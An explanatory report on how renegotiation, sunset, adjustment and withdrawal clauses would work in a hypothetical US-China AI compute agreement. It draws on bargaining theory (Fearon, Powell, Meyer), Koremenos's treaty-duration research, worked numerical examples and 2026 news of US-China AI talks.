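# Renegotiation, sunset and adjustment clauses in AI compute agreements when power is shifting

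## Compute agreements, chip dependence and the clauses that let a treaty change

A compute agreement is an agreement between states that limits or monitors the computing power, or compute, that developers use to build artificial intelligence. Developers train a large AI model by using specialised chips to process a great deal of text or other data and gradually adjust the billions of numbers that determine how the model behaves. The unit for this work is the floating-point operation (FLOP), one addition or multiplication of two numbers. Negotiators can therefore set a limit on training as a number of FLOP, much as arms control treaties limit the number of missiles.

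Researchers have drafted AI compute agreements, but no two governments have announced one. A state might sign because it fears the consequences of unrestricted AI development, or because it needs chips that another state can withhold. That need can weaken with time. A state that learns to make its own chips gives up less by walking away, and may come to see the terms it accepted as a bad bargain. Treaty lawyers can plan for change with several kinds of clause, from expiry dates to withdrawal rights, which differ a good deal in whom they benefit.

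### What a compute agreement would do

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US nonprofit that wants governments to prohibit the development of superhuman AI, published a draft treaty between the United States and China in November 2025. According to MIRI's *Summary*, developers would have to report any training run above 10²² FLOP and open it to inspectors. The draft prohibits training above 10²⁴ FLOP and post-training (further training of an existing model) above 10²³ FLOP. According to an estimate MIRI cites, developers had already trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times the prohibited level, by 2025. The proposal is strict, but states could use the same mechanisms with a much higher compute threshold.

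A FLOP limit is hard to enforce unless somebody can count the chips. Under the draft, states would move every cluster with more capacity than 16 Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip, into facilities that an international body monitors. Sixteen H100s cost roughly $500,000 in 2025, and a well-funded university laboratory may own about that many. The chips' speed helps explain the low threshold. An H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak, so sixteen would need about a week to reach the reporting level of 10²² FLOP and about two years to reach the prohibited level of 10²⁴. Real training runs take longer because they fall short of the peak. An unmonitored cluster just under the capacity threshold could therefore reach the reporting level fairly quickly, but could hardly reach the prohibited one unless its owner joined it to others.

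Joining clusters is a main worry in the verification literature. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, examined how governments such as those of the United States and China could check each other's compliance. They prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres because developers may learn to spread one training run over many sites, hidden sites may be hard to find, and few companies make the chips. Inspectors could start at once by visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras. Alternatively, new chips could report their own location, which a verifier would check by timing their replies to servers in known places. Anyone who extracted the secret key from such a chip could fake its location.

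Scher and Thiergart describe a kind of bookkeeping for checking what chips are doing, as well as where they are. The operator keeps a register of chip activity, and a verifier re-runs a sample of the declared work in a data centre that both sides trust. The operator passes if the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run. Another method restricts how fast data can move in and out of a group of, say, 128 chips, so that the group can still answer users' queries but cannot contribute efficiently to a larger training run. Scher and Thiergart think verification is probably feasible, given strong political will and physical access, but they also say that the vast majority of these methods need years of research first. An agreement signed soon would probably begin with human inspectors and change its methods later, so its verification rules would need revision even if the rest of the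 agreement stayed the same.

### Why control of chips gives bargaining power

Nvidia designs most AI chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates them, on machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. MIRI notes further bottlenecks in components such as high-bandwidth memory. A government that can stop sales at one of these points can slow a rival's AI development without using force. Marciniak (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, argues more generally that control over such bottlenecks may give states structural power that does not come directly from military superiority.

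Chip dependence is the extent to which a state's AI development relies on chips, or chipmaking tools, that another state can withhold. It gives bargaining power by affecting what each side would get without an agreement, its outside option. In this section, the leading state is the one that controls the chips, and the rising state is the one whose dependence on them is falling. While dependence is high, the rising state faces years of slower development without an agreement. The leading state can then offer chips in exchange for limits and inspections, and the rising state may accept.

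Chip control also improves the leading state's position if there is no deal. Scher and Thiergart observe that the United States might not need international cooperation if strong export controls and very strong security around its models preserved its lead. Washington could then govern the most advanced development through domestic law, at least in the short term. So a leading state has the most to trade when it least needs a deal, and its chips may give it less bargaining power by the time it wants one.

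On 20 November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the H200, Nvidia's second-tier chip, was still the most advanced one China could buy under licence, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Four days earlier, the US Commerce Department had tightened the rules further, including those on Chinese firms that rent computing power in overseas data centres. Trump suggested in a Fox News interview that the United States could let China buy Nvidia's better Blackwell chips after newer designs have overtaken them, which he expected to take two or three years, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*.

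Bessent also spoke of a "paucity of orders" from China for the H200, as Chinese firms "try to build out their own chip stack", though he thought them probably many years behind. Bessent has a stake in the matter. Chinese developers may need the H200 less than they did, or Beijing may be accepting slower progress now to escape US leverage later. Either way, an offer of H200s wins fewer concessions than it would from an eager customer. How long the United States keeps this leverage depends largely on how fast Chinese chip production grows.

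The United States only partly controls the supply of chips. TSMC and ASML answer to the Taiwanese and Dutch governments as well as to US pressure, so a US promise to keep supplying chips, or a threat to stop, depends partly on the cooperation of other states.

### What exists in December 2026

There appears to be no binding limit on training compute between the United States and China or among a wider group of states. The European Union's AI Act comes closest. It attaches extra duties to models above a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP but does not prohibit training them.

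Washington and Beijing have a set of talks on AI. China's commerce ministry said on 24 September that the two countries had held their first dialogue on AI during trade consultations in the United States (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Late on 25 September, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping in Washington, the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the next meeting was due by November and that the two sides would also open a channel to discuss serious incidents. He added that nobody had made clear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other.

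Before the leaders met again in Shenzhen, Bessent described an agenda of preventing misunderstandings, sharing good practice in testing advanced models, keeping human judgment in control and setting up the alert channel, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. His list did not include limits on compute. On 19 November Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, according to the Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Trump afterwards told reporters that he and Xi had agreed to create certain joint safety mechanisms, according to TVN24's *Trump i Xi porozumieli się w sprawie AI*. It is not clear whether officials also held the formal session of the Dialogue that the White House had promised by November.

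The most specific result concerns weapons. Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, neither government put this in a written statement after the talks. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor compliance. Because the understanding is oral and has no set dates, revision procedure or exit terms, the problems of treaty design do not yet apply to it.

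Trump's position makes a compute agreement unlikely in the near term. At the Shenzhen summit he warned that regulation could hamper innovation (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026), and he has said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation". His administration has preferred a voluntary domestic accord with American companies, which does not bind any other state. On 3 December officials met the signatories to set dates for implementing it. The deadlines are 31 December for an outside auditor at each company and 31 January 2027 for minimum internal controls, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

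The United States and China are already used to bargaining with an expiry date in view. Their trade truce, struck in October 2025, now runs until 10 January 2027, and Trump and Xi expect to meet again before then at the G20 summit in Miami, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

### The clauses

The names of treaty clauses vary between fields, so it helps to define them. In the hypothetical examples, a leading state and a rising state have capped training runs at 10²⁴ FLOP, and the leading state supplies chips under licence in return.

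- A sunset clause ends an agreement, or one of its limits, on a set date unless the parties extend it. Example: the cap expires on 1 January 2032 unless both governments agree in writing to prolong it.
- A renegotiation clause obliges the parties to reopen stated terms at a set time or event. Example: the two governments must meet to reconsider the licences once the rising state makes half of its AI chips at home.
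- An adjustment procedure lets the parties change stated limits by a decision that binds all of them without new ratification. Example: a council of the parties lowers the cap to 5 × 10²³ FLOP, and the new figure binds everyone six months later.
- An amendment changes the treaty text and binds only the states that ratify it. Example: the parties add a limit on the computing power that companies use to run finished models, and a state whose parliament rejects the addition stays under the old text.
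- An escape clause lets a party suspend an obligation for a time, at a cost, and stay in the agreement. Example: after a major cyberattack a state may exceed the cap for six months if it gives up part of its chip allocation.
- A withdrawal clause lets a party leave lawfully, usually after a notice period. Example: a state gives twelve months' notice and is free of the cap when the year is up.

Some treaties also contain a survival clause, which keeps certain obligations in force for a time after a party leaves. Investment lawyers call this a sunset clause, which is confusing because an ordinary sunset clause ends obligations. Defection means breaking an agreement, openly or in secret, without using any lawful exit.

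Renegotiation, sunset and adjustment clauses differ in what starts a change, who must consent to it, and the default outcome, meaning what applies if the parties don't agree.

| Clause | What starts the change | Who must consent | What applies without agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunset | The calendar | All parties, to extend | The limit ends |
| Renegotiation | A set date or event | All parties, to any new term | Old terms continue or lapse, depending on the text |
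| Adjustment | A proposal under the treaty's procedure | The majority or consensus that the treaty requires | The existing limit stays |
| Amendment | A proposal to change the text | Each state for itself, by ratifying | The old text still binds states that do not ratify |
| Escape | One party's claim that a stated condition holds | Often nobody beforehand, though others may review the claim | The obligation resumes when the time is up |
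| Withdrawal | One party's notice | Nobody | The party is free after the notice period |

Treaties usually combine several of these clauses, as MIRI's draft does with its rules on updating thresholds, periodic review and withdrawal. The right to withdraw affects how all the other clauses work. A state that dislikes the result of a renegotiation, or a new limit that a majority has adopted, can leave, and the other parties know this. In an agreement between two states, one withdrawal ends the agreement.

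### Why the default outcome matters

The renegotiation row is the only one in the table without a fixed answer in its last column, and much depends on how the drafters fill it in. Five years after the imaginary agreement is signed, the rising state makes most of its own chips, and the parties hold the review conference that the treaty requires. In invented numbers, the leading state gets 10 and the rising state 4 under the old terms, while without any agreement they would get 5 and 6. The total is still higher with the agreement, at 14 against 11. If the parties can divide the 14 differently by changing licences and inspections, any revision that gives the rising state between 6 and 9 leaves neither side worse off than it would be with no agreement.

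Suppose first that the old terms continue if the conference fails. The leading state has little reason to concede anything, since failure leaves it with its 10. The rising state can threaten to withdraw, but if it leaves, trading partners may retaliate and other governments may trust its signature less. If these losses amount to 3, withdrawal is worth 6 − 3 = 3, less than the 4 it already has, so it stays on terms it resents. If they amount to 1, withdrawal is worth 5, and the leading state must offer at least that to keep it in.

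Now suppose the terms lapse if the conference fails. Failure gives the rising state 6 at no exit cost and cuts the leading state from 10 to 5. The agenda and the balance of power are the same, but the rising state can now hold out for something between 6 and 9. The agreement is also more fragile, because a change of government or an unrelated quarrel can stop the parties from agreeing in time, and the cap then disappears although both would have preferred to keep it. These payoffs cover only the two states. If the cap was protecting third countries from a dangerous technology, they lose too, and they have no say at the conference.

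Some agreements stay in force when the parties fail to agree on changes, while others lapse unless they are extended. The review conferences of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2015 and 2022 ended without an agreed final document, and the treaty stayed in force unchanged. The US–China trade truce, however, has to be extended to continue. Guo Shan, an economist at Hutong Research, told CNA that nobody would have extended it without talks between the two sides.

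### Technical drift and power shift

An agreement's terms can become outdated because the balance of power shifts or because technology changes what a fixed limit achieves. The second problem, technical drift, can occur whichever party is stronger. MIRI warns that better algorithms and hardware make it easier to train a dangerous system. Suppose, for illustration, that developers needed half as much compute each year to reach the same result. After three years, a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would permit a model that had required 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP at signature, so the cap would have lost most of its effect even if every party had complied. Cheaper hardware doesn't change what developers can achieve with a given number of FLOP, but it lets more people afford a cluster large enough to be worth hiding.

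A power shift is a change in the parties' outside options while the agreement is in force. For example, the rising state may open its own chip factories and no longer need the licences. The cap still covers the same models, but one party's reason for accepting it has changed.

A remedy for technical drift can fail to address a power shift, and vice versa. An expert body that periodically lowers the cap deals well with drift, at least where both states still want a binding cap. It can't help a rising state that objects to intrusive inspections or to the price it pays for chips it could now make itself, and a lower cap may strengthen that objection. A sunset clause forces the parties to face a power shift, but it is a clumsy way to update a technical figure because it puts the whole agreement at risk.

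Technical drift and power shifts will often occur together. An algorithm that halves the compute needed to train a model also halves the chips a state must import to train it, so drift can itself cause a power shift. Negotiators will then have trouble judging each other's motives. The rising state may present a demand based on its new strength as a technical correction, and the leading state may refuse an honest correction because it suspects such a demand.

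Two states that sign a compute agreement while one still depends on the other's chips can decide in advance when they will reopen the terms and what happens if they then fail to agree. Otherwise, they must sign fixed terms and risk the rising state breaking them once it no longer needs the chips. Which choice better preserves the limits on AI development?

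## Why a shift in power strains an agreement with fixed terms

Fixed terms are fragile when one party expects to grow stronger, because that party cannot credibly promise not to use its added strength later. Political scientists call this the commitment problem. They developed the idea to explain wars, but it applies to any bargain that no court can enforce, which would include a compute agreement.

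### The commitment problem

War destroys part of what the two sides are fighting over, so there should be some peaceful division that leaves both better off than fighting. Governments that understand this still go to war, and James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) gives two main reasons. Governments hide or misrepresent their strength and determination, and they sometimes cannot trust each other to keep a deal that both would like.

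A coming power shift can produce this lack of trust. Suppose that state A is weak this year and will be much stronger next year, while state B could attack now with good chances of winning. A would like to prevent an attack by promising B generous terms for years. But next year A will be able to demand more, and B will do better to give way than to fight a stronger opponent. B knows that nobody can hold A to its promise. The most A can credibly offer is everything in dispute this year, plus whatever B could still obtain afterwards as the weaker party. If B values that less than attacking now, it attacks, even though both states would have preferred the long-term deal.

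Neither state has to be greedy or mistaken for this to happen. In Fearon's model the two governments understand each other's motives perfectly and agree about who is stronger. The declining state fears the peace it will have to accept later. Fearon's example is Germany in 1914, whose leaders worried that a stronger Russia would press harder in the Balkans and destabilise their ally Austria-Hungary. Russia could in principle have promised restraint, but Fearon thinks the promise would have been so obviously unenforceable that it was not worth proposing. He thinks this fear made Berlin much more willing to risk war, though it did not cause the war by itself.

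Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, worked out how large the shift has to be. He pictures two sides dividing a stream of benefits, one portion in each period. Either side can stop bargaining and lock in a share by force, which wastes part of the stream. Let B be the value of the whole stream, and M₁(t) and M₂(t) what sides 1 and 2 can lock in at time t. Let δ be the discount factor, a number a little below 1 by which both sides mark down benefits that arrive one period later. If side 1 is growing stronger, bargaining breaks down when

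δM₁(t+1) − M₁(t) > B − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)].

The left side measures how much side 1's power grows in one period. The right side is the bargaining surplus, which is what the two sides gain by avoiding the wasteful option. Bargaining therefore fails when the shift in power in a single period exceeds the surplus. For example, if war would destroy a fifth of the value at stake and both states are patient, the declining state prefers to attack when its rival's chance of victory is about to jump by more than 25 percentage points.

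Powell applies the same logic to conflicts well short of war, such as coups and political parties entrenching their policies before they lose office. With compute, the leading state could try to lock in its position by refusing a deal and withholding chips while the rising state still needs them. If the two do reach an agreement, the rising state could leave once it no longer needs the chips.

The empirical evidence for the mechanism is weaker than the mathematical argument. In a later chapter, *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, Powell finds the strongest statistical support in the politics of American states. He cites a study by Rui de Figueiredo that supports the idea that a party gives the governor a line-item veto (the power to strike single items from a budget) when it expects to lose the legislature but keep the governorship. Powell concedes that such findings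 have limited relevance where institutions are weak, as they are between countries.

### Fixed terms over six years

A simple example, with invented numbers in arbitrary units, shows how much the parties lose to the commitment problem. A compute agreement is worth 100 a year to two states together. When they sign in year 0, the leading state's outside option, meaning what it would get without the agreement, is 50 a year, and the rising state's is 20. The agreement therefore creates a gain of 30. They split it equally, so the leading state receives 65 and the rising state 35. Each year the rising state makes more of its own chips, so its outside option grows by 5 and the leading state's falls by 5.

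Under fixed terms, the rising state is better off inside the agreement in years 1 and 2. In year 3 it would get 35 inside or outside. In year 4 it would still get 35 inside but could get 40 outside, so it leaves. The table compares this with a version in which the two states split the gain from the agreement equally again in year 3. Each would get 35 that year without an agreement, so each receives 50 with one.

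| Year | Outside option, leading state | Outside option, rising state | Fixed terms, leading state | Fixed terms, rising state | New split in year 3, leading state | New split in year 3, rising state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 20 | 65 | 35 | 65 | 35 |
| 1 | 45 | 25 | 65 | 35 | 65 | 35 |
| 2 | 40 | 30 | 65 | 35 | 65 | 35 |
| 3 | 35 | 35 | 65 | 35 | 50 | 50 |
| 4 | 30 | 40 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 50 |
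| 5 | 25 | 45 | 25 | 45 | 50 | 50 |
| Total | 225 | 195 | 315 | 225 | 345 | 255 |

Both states do better with the new split. The leading state gives up 15 in year 3 but is 20 better off in year 4 and 25 better off in year 5. Together the two states collect 600 instead of 540, because without the new split the rising state leaves and they lose a joint gain of 30 in each of the following two years.

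The comparison favours scheduled talks because it assumes that, without a renegotiation clause, the leading state does nothing while the rising state leaves. The leading state could instead offer better terms in year 4 of its own accord, and it would rather wait until then. If it keeps its 65 through year 3 and splits the gain equally only in year 4, it ends with 350 and the rising state with 250. If it concedes just enough to keep the rising state in, giving it 40 in year 4 and 45 in year 5, the leading state ends with 375 and the rising state with 225, no more than the rising state would have had by leaving. So the two states may well agree that the terms must change and still disagree about when and by how much.

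### How long fixed terms last

The rising state stays as long as the agreement pays at least as much as leaving would. It starts 15 above its outside option, and the power shift uses up 5 of that margin each year, so the terms last three years. A yearly exit cost, such as trade that partners withhold for as long as the state stays outside, adds to the margin. In general:

years the terms last ≈ (rising state's share of the gain + its yearly exit cost) ÷ yearly shift in its outside option.

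With an exit cost of 10 a year, the terms last (15 + 10) ÷ 5 = 5 years. If exit were free and the rising state's outside option grew by 10 a year instead of 5, the terms would last 1.5 years. A one-time exit cost, such as a burst of bad publicity, matters less to a government that plans far ahead, because it can spread the loss over many years outside the agreement.

By the same calculation, fixed terms could last at most six years if the rising state is free to leave and its outside option keeps growing at that speed. That is how long they would last if it took the whole gain of 30 at signature, so no division of the benefits could make them last longer.

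Everything so far assumes that the leading state's outside option falls by as much as the rising state's grows, so the gain from cooperating stays at 30. If the leading state could still get 50 without an agreement however many chips its rival made, the gain would shrink by 5 a year. An equal split would last three years before it had to be renegotiated, the next would last a year and a half, and the one after that nine months. By year 6 there would be no gain left to divide, and renegotiation could not save the agreement. Whether the gain from a compute agreement lasts therefore depends partly on why the states signed. If the rising state signed only to get chips, the gain may disappear once it can make its own. If both states fear unrestricted AI development, much of the gain should survive, and only its division needs to change.

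Negotiators cannot observe any of these quantities directly, and a government's estimate of its own outside option will involve a lot of guesswork. The rule is more useful for identifying what should bring a review date forward, such as faster progress in the rising state's chip industry, than for calculating the date.

### What the example leaves out

Talks can fail. Suppose the agreement lapses if the parties cannot agree on a new split in year 3. Over years 3 to 5, the leading state gets 150 if the talks succeed and 90 if they fail. Without a renegotiation clause, the leading state gets 120 if the rising state leaves in year 4. The leading state should therefore want the clause only if it thinks the talks are more likely to succeed than fail. If the old terms instead continue after a failure, the leading state gets 120, the same as without a clause, so it risks nothing by agreeing to talk.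 The rising state gets 150 if the talks succeed and 120 if they fail, whether the agreement lapses or the old terms continue, so it has no reason to object.

The example also assumes that each state knows the other's outside option. In practice, the rising state will know more about its own chip production than the leading state does, and the leading state cannot find out simply by asking. Fearon shows that if claiming to be strong wins better terms, a weak state will make the claim as readily as a strong one, so the claim carries no information.

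A strong state may also be unable to prove its strength. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Japan had better intelligence than Russia and a better army than most Europeans believed. Almost all historians who have studied the case closely think its government was willing to compromise. But to convince Russia of its strength, Japan would have had to reveal how it planned to win, and Russia, confident that Japan would not dare to attack, conceded little. A rising state could face a similar difficulty at a review conference if proof of its new chip capacity also showed the leading state where to aim its next export controls.

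In the example, the rising state might defect well before year 4, because it could secretly train above the cap while keeping its chips and other benefits, worth 35 a year.

Finally, the two states in the example look only one year ahead, while real governments plan further. Over ten years, the leading state collects 365 under fixed terms that the rising state abandons in year 4. If the leading state could instead hold its position at 50 a year by refusing to sign and withholding chips, it would collect 500. It would then reject the fixed terms, and also equal splits renegotiated every three years, which bring it only 470 as its outside option falls. It would accept an agreement in which it concedes just enough each year to keep the rising state in, because that brings 545. Scheduled renegotiation can therefore deter a leading state from signing if it expects to lose too much at each round.

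It is doubtful that a leading state can hold its position by withholding chips, since a complete cut-off would give its rival more reason to hurry to develop its own chips. The calculation still shows which party has the earlier motive to break off the agreement. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, point out that rising states keep the peace in the models of Fearon and Powell because peace lets them go on growing. They add that the models fit some important cases badly, and name Germany and Japan in the Second World War as weak but rising states that went to war. Subject to that caution, a rising state has most reason to comply in the early years of a compute agreement, when the leading state has most reason to pull out. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, goes much further and argues that commitment problems, more than private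 information, contribute to a significant risk of war in the period before one state develops superintelligent AI.

### Why a rising state asks for easier exit

A state that foresees its own rise can bargain over a treaty's clauses before it signs. Meyer (2010) calls such a state "ascendant" and builds an account of treaty design on this point in *Power, Exit Costs, and Renegotiation in International Law*.

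1. Governments already have expectations about who will grow stronger when they design an agreement.
2. Provisions that raise the cost of exit keep the agreed rules stable.
3. Stable rules affect who gets what, because they preserve a division that the parties made while the ascendant state was still weak.
4. By accepting high exit costs, the ascendant state gives up the better terms that it could have won later. Meyer treats this as an opportunity cost of joining.
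5. Before it joins, it will therefore often require either a larger share of the benefits or cheaper exit, through a withdrawal clause, a sunset clause or provisions that affect the agreement's legal status.

In the six-year example, suppose the leading state insists on provisions that would reduce a departing party's payoff by 10 a year. The rising state then stays through year 5 and collects 35 × 6 = 210. Free exit in year 4 would have given it 225, so it needs another 15 over the six years, or 2.5 a year, to accept the provisions. The leading state should agree to this, because it would collect 62.5 a year, or 375 in total, against 315 if the rising state can leave freely. The rising state, however, would prefer an equal split from year 3, which gives it 255. The exit provisions also only postpone the problem. By year 6 the rising state could get 50 outside the agreement, or 40 after the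 exit penalty, and would leave terms that give it 37.5.

Making exit easy also has drawbacks. *International Agreements, Economic Sovereignty and Exit*, a CESifo working paper, presents a model in which the possibility that a country will leave reduces how far states should cooperate at the start. Exits in that model arise from uncertainty about domestic politics rather than changes in power, but the same caution applies when power is shifting. A leading state would hesitate to open its data centres to foreign inspectors, or to license large numbers of chips, in return for limits that its partner could easily drop in three years.

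Meyer uses his argument to explain several patterns that have puzzled international lawyers. States with poor records of compliance sometimes join agreements as often as states with good records, or more often. Weak agreements often become more constraining over time, presumably because a state that has finished rising no longer loses much by committing itself. Multilateral agreements are also more likely than bilateral ones to be easy to leave. A compute agreement between the United States and China would be bilateral, so past practice may be a poor guide to the exit terms a rising China would expect.

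The Non-Proliferation Treaty may be an example. According to the book *Networked Nonproliferation*, the treaty's original term was 25 years because the United States' European allies, worried about its effects on their security and economies, demanded it. This matches Meyer's account in that a party afraid of being stuck with bad terms asked for an end date, but the allies' motive fits less well. They were unsure how the treaty and the technology would turn out, which is closer to the political scientist Barbara Koremenos's models of uncertainty than to the case of a state that expects to gain power.

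Meyer's argument also assumes that governments care about terms many years away. Leaders who expect to lose office before power shifts may accept an agreement that is hard to leave in return for chips now, leaving their successors with a bargain they resent.

### Does a renegotiation clause only set a date for the dispute?

The main objection to scheduled renegotiation follows from Fearon. No clause can commit the rising state to restraint in year 3, including one that reopens the terms that year. When the date comes, the rising state will use all its new strength, the leading state will resist, and the agreement may collapse. On this view, the clause gives both sides time to prepare for the dispute but does not prevent it.

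The clause does leave the rising state free to use its strength, as the objection says, but it makes that state's promise much shorter. Under indefinite fixed terms, the rising state must promise to honour a bargain even after leaving would serve it better. If a clause reopens the terms before that point, the state only has to promise to stay until the next reopening date, and it has no reason to leave earlier. Neither state then has to trust the other to keep terms that no longer suit it.

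Powell's condition supports this reply as long as the shift is gradual. In the example, power moves by 5 a year and cooperation is worth 30, so there is room for a concession every year. Powell also describes a model of Fearon's in which each piece of territory a state gains makes it stronger and so able to demand more. The other state gives up a little at a time and never fights, provided that small concessions produce only small changes in power. Each demand leaves it indifferent between fighting and giving way.

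A large jump in power can prevent an agreement if both states foresee it. Suppose that an agreement gives them 100 a year to divide. Both know that the rising state's outside option will jump from 20 to 60 within a year, and that the leading state can lock in 50 a year by refusing to sign. The rising state can offer the leading state the whole 100 in year 0, but from year 1 it will never accept less than 60, so the leading state can then count on at most 40 a year. Over ten years, the leading state would get at most 460 by signing, against 500 by refusing. Talks in year 1 cannot fix this, because the rising state would not later honour any bargain good enough to make the leading state sign now. If nobody foresees the jump, the prospects are better, because the leading state signs and the two can still divide 100 in year 1 if they meet before the rising state walks out.

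It is unclear how often such jumps happen. Powell thinks very large shifts may be rare, because a state that sees itself weakening can put more resources into defending its position. But his models have only two players, and a third state that changes sides can quickly shift the balance between the other two. If the Dutch or Taiwanese governments stopped supporting US export controls, for example, China's chip dependence could fall much faster than its own factories alone would allow.

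Concessions can also cause sudden shifts in power. Powell's example is a mountain pass, which gives whoever holds it an immediate military advantage. Fearon's is the group of small islands near Leningrad that Stalin demanded from Finland in 1939. The Finns refused partly because they expected him to use the islands to press for more, and the two countries fought a war that both had wanted to avoid. In a compute agreement, the closest equivalent is chipmaking machines, because they let the rising state make its own chips, whereas a batch of finished chips is obsolete within a few years. A leading state that has to concede something at each review would do better to offer chips, lighter inspections or money than machines, because those concessions add less to what its partner can demand at the next review.

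Fearon notes that a state which fears attack may gain by limiting its own new strength. He interprets the old European practice of "compensation", in which a state that won territory let its rivals make matching gains, as an example of this. A rising state could agree at signature that any chips it makes at home will count towards the agreement's limits and go into monitored facilities. Each new factory would then give it less of an advantage, and the leading state would have less reason to refuse a deal.

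The objection is weaker still because, without a clause, the rising state may have to threaten to leave before talks begin. The parties can reopen an agreement whenever they both want to, but the leading state gains by waiting. Wu (2024), in a workshop paper on 473 investment treaties over 50 years, argues that countries which import capital have used the threat of withdrawal in this way as competition for access to their markets has strengthened their bargaining position. Terminations reveal only the threats that ended a treaty, so we cannot use them to count the threats that won better terms. A renegotiation clause lets the rising state start talks without a threat, but whether it gets better terms depends on the default outcome.

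## Sunset clauses and limited duration

A sunset clause ends a limit on a set date unless the parties agree to extend it. Governments use limited terms more often than one might expect, and Barbara Koremenos has done much of the research on why. Her two formal models describe states that sign an agreement without knowing how it will turn out. The parties to a compute agreement would face that uncertainty too, but they would also have a different problem, because they would have a fair idea at signature which of them was going to gain strength.

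### Learning how an agreement divides the gains

In the first model, from Koremenos (2001), *Loosening the Ties that Bind*, two parties expect to benefit from an agreement but cannot tell in advance how it will divide the benefits.

1. The parties sign, knowing that the division may turn out to favour either of them.
2. As the agreement operates, they see results and learn which side it favours.
3. The results also vary for reasons that have nothing to do with the agreement. Koremenos calls this variation noise.
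4. The parties can limit the agreement's duration and renegotiate when it ends, using what they have learned. The talks cost time and effort.
5. The more uncertain the division, the more the parties gain from a limited term. The more noise there is, the less they learn, and the less a limited term is worth to them.

Two states that cap training runs may not know which of them the cap will hurt more. One may turn out to have better algorithms and so get more from the permitted FLOP. After a year they can compare how their AI industries have done, but a recession or a lucky discovery will also have affected the figures.

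An example with invented numbers shows how noise and the cost of talks affect the decision. Let r be the noise in one year's results divided by the initial uncertainty, both measured as variances. By a standard statistical formula, n years of results resolve a fraction n/(n + r) of the uncertainty. Suppose the agreement runs for 12 years, the parties can hold talks once, and they lose an average of 8 a year under a wrong division because the loser cheats or keeps threatening to leave. If talks reduce this loss by the fraction of uncertainty resolved, then talks after n years are worth 8 × n/(n + r) × (12 − n).

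If noise and initial uncertainty are equal (r = 1), the best time to renegotiate is after three years, and the talks are worth 54. If the noise is nine times as large, the best time is after five years, and the talks are worth 20. If the talks cost 30 to hold, the parties should renegotiate only in the first case.

Good inspections would reduce the noise. A state that knows how much compute its partner has used, and for what, can judge the effect of the cap sooner than one that must infer this from product launches and share prices. So an agreement with strong monitoring can sensibly have a shorter term than one without it. Koremenos uses the model to explain the Non-Proliferation Treaty's 25-year term.

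### Insurance against shocks

In the second model, from Koremenos (2005), *Contracting around International Uncertainty*, outside events that nobody can control change what the agreement is worth to each party after signature. A state that foresees this risk may refuse to sign. A limited duration works as insurance, because an unlucky state is stuck with the bad terms for only a few years. The model predicts that states will use limited durations more when uncertainty is greater, more when they dislike risk, and less when such durations are more burdensome.

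Suppose a state would get an average of 50 a year under an agreement and 40 a year without one. Soon after it signs, an event will change its payoff under the agreement to either 95 or 5 a year, with equal probability. A government that doesn't mind risk signs, because the average is 50. Economists often model a cautious government by valuing each payoff at its square root. Such a government values this gamble the same as a certain 36 a year, which is less than the 40 it would get without the agreement, so it refuses.

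Now suppose the agreement ends after five years and the parties then sign a new one that pays 50 a year for another five. The cautious government values the ten years at about 43 a year, so it signs. If the new talks and the disruption around them cost it 6 a year in the second half, the value falls just below 40 and the government refuses again. If the shock is milder and leaves the government with 80 or 20, it values the gamble at 45 and needs no sunset clause.

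On this account, a sunset clause can allow an agreement that the parties would otherwise reject, so including one does not necessarily mean they are half-hearted.

### The evidence from 234 treaties

Koremenos tested the second model on a random sample from the United Nations Treaty Series, where governments register their agreements. The sample has since grown to 234 agreements on economics, the environment, human rights and security, concluded between 1925 and 2004. The working paper *The Continent of International Law* (Koremenos, 2009) explains how her team coded them. One group of coders answered more than 500 questions about each agreement's text, including its duration. Other researchers studied the agreement's aims and historical background and judged which problems its parties were trying to solve. Separating the two jobs made it less likely that a coder who had just read a sunset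 clause would look for uncertainty to explain it.

Koremenos (2019), *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, classified an agreement as highly uncertain if changes or shocks could cause the division of gains to vary substantially over time, or if there was great uncertainty about how the agreement would work in practice. A 1973 investment agreement between France and Mauritius was classified this way. Mauritius depended on a single crop, sugar, and had ethnic divisions and a fast-growing population, so the coders reasoned that a crisis might tempt it to nationalise foreign firms and that neither government could foresee how cooperation would develop.

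By this measure, 60 per cent of the 234 agreements were highly uncertain. In the working paper's earlier sample of 145, the share was 80 per cent for economic agreements, 68 per cent for security, 48 per cent for environmental and 43 per cent for human rights. Economic agreements are also more likely than environmental ones to have a limited duration. Koremenos's book *The Continent of International Law* (2016) reports that over 80 per cent of economic agreements have one, against just over half of environmental agreements, and that the typical agreement in the whole sample does too.

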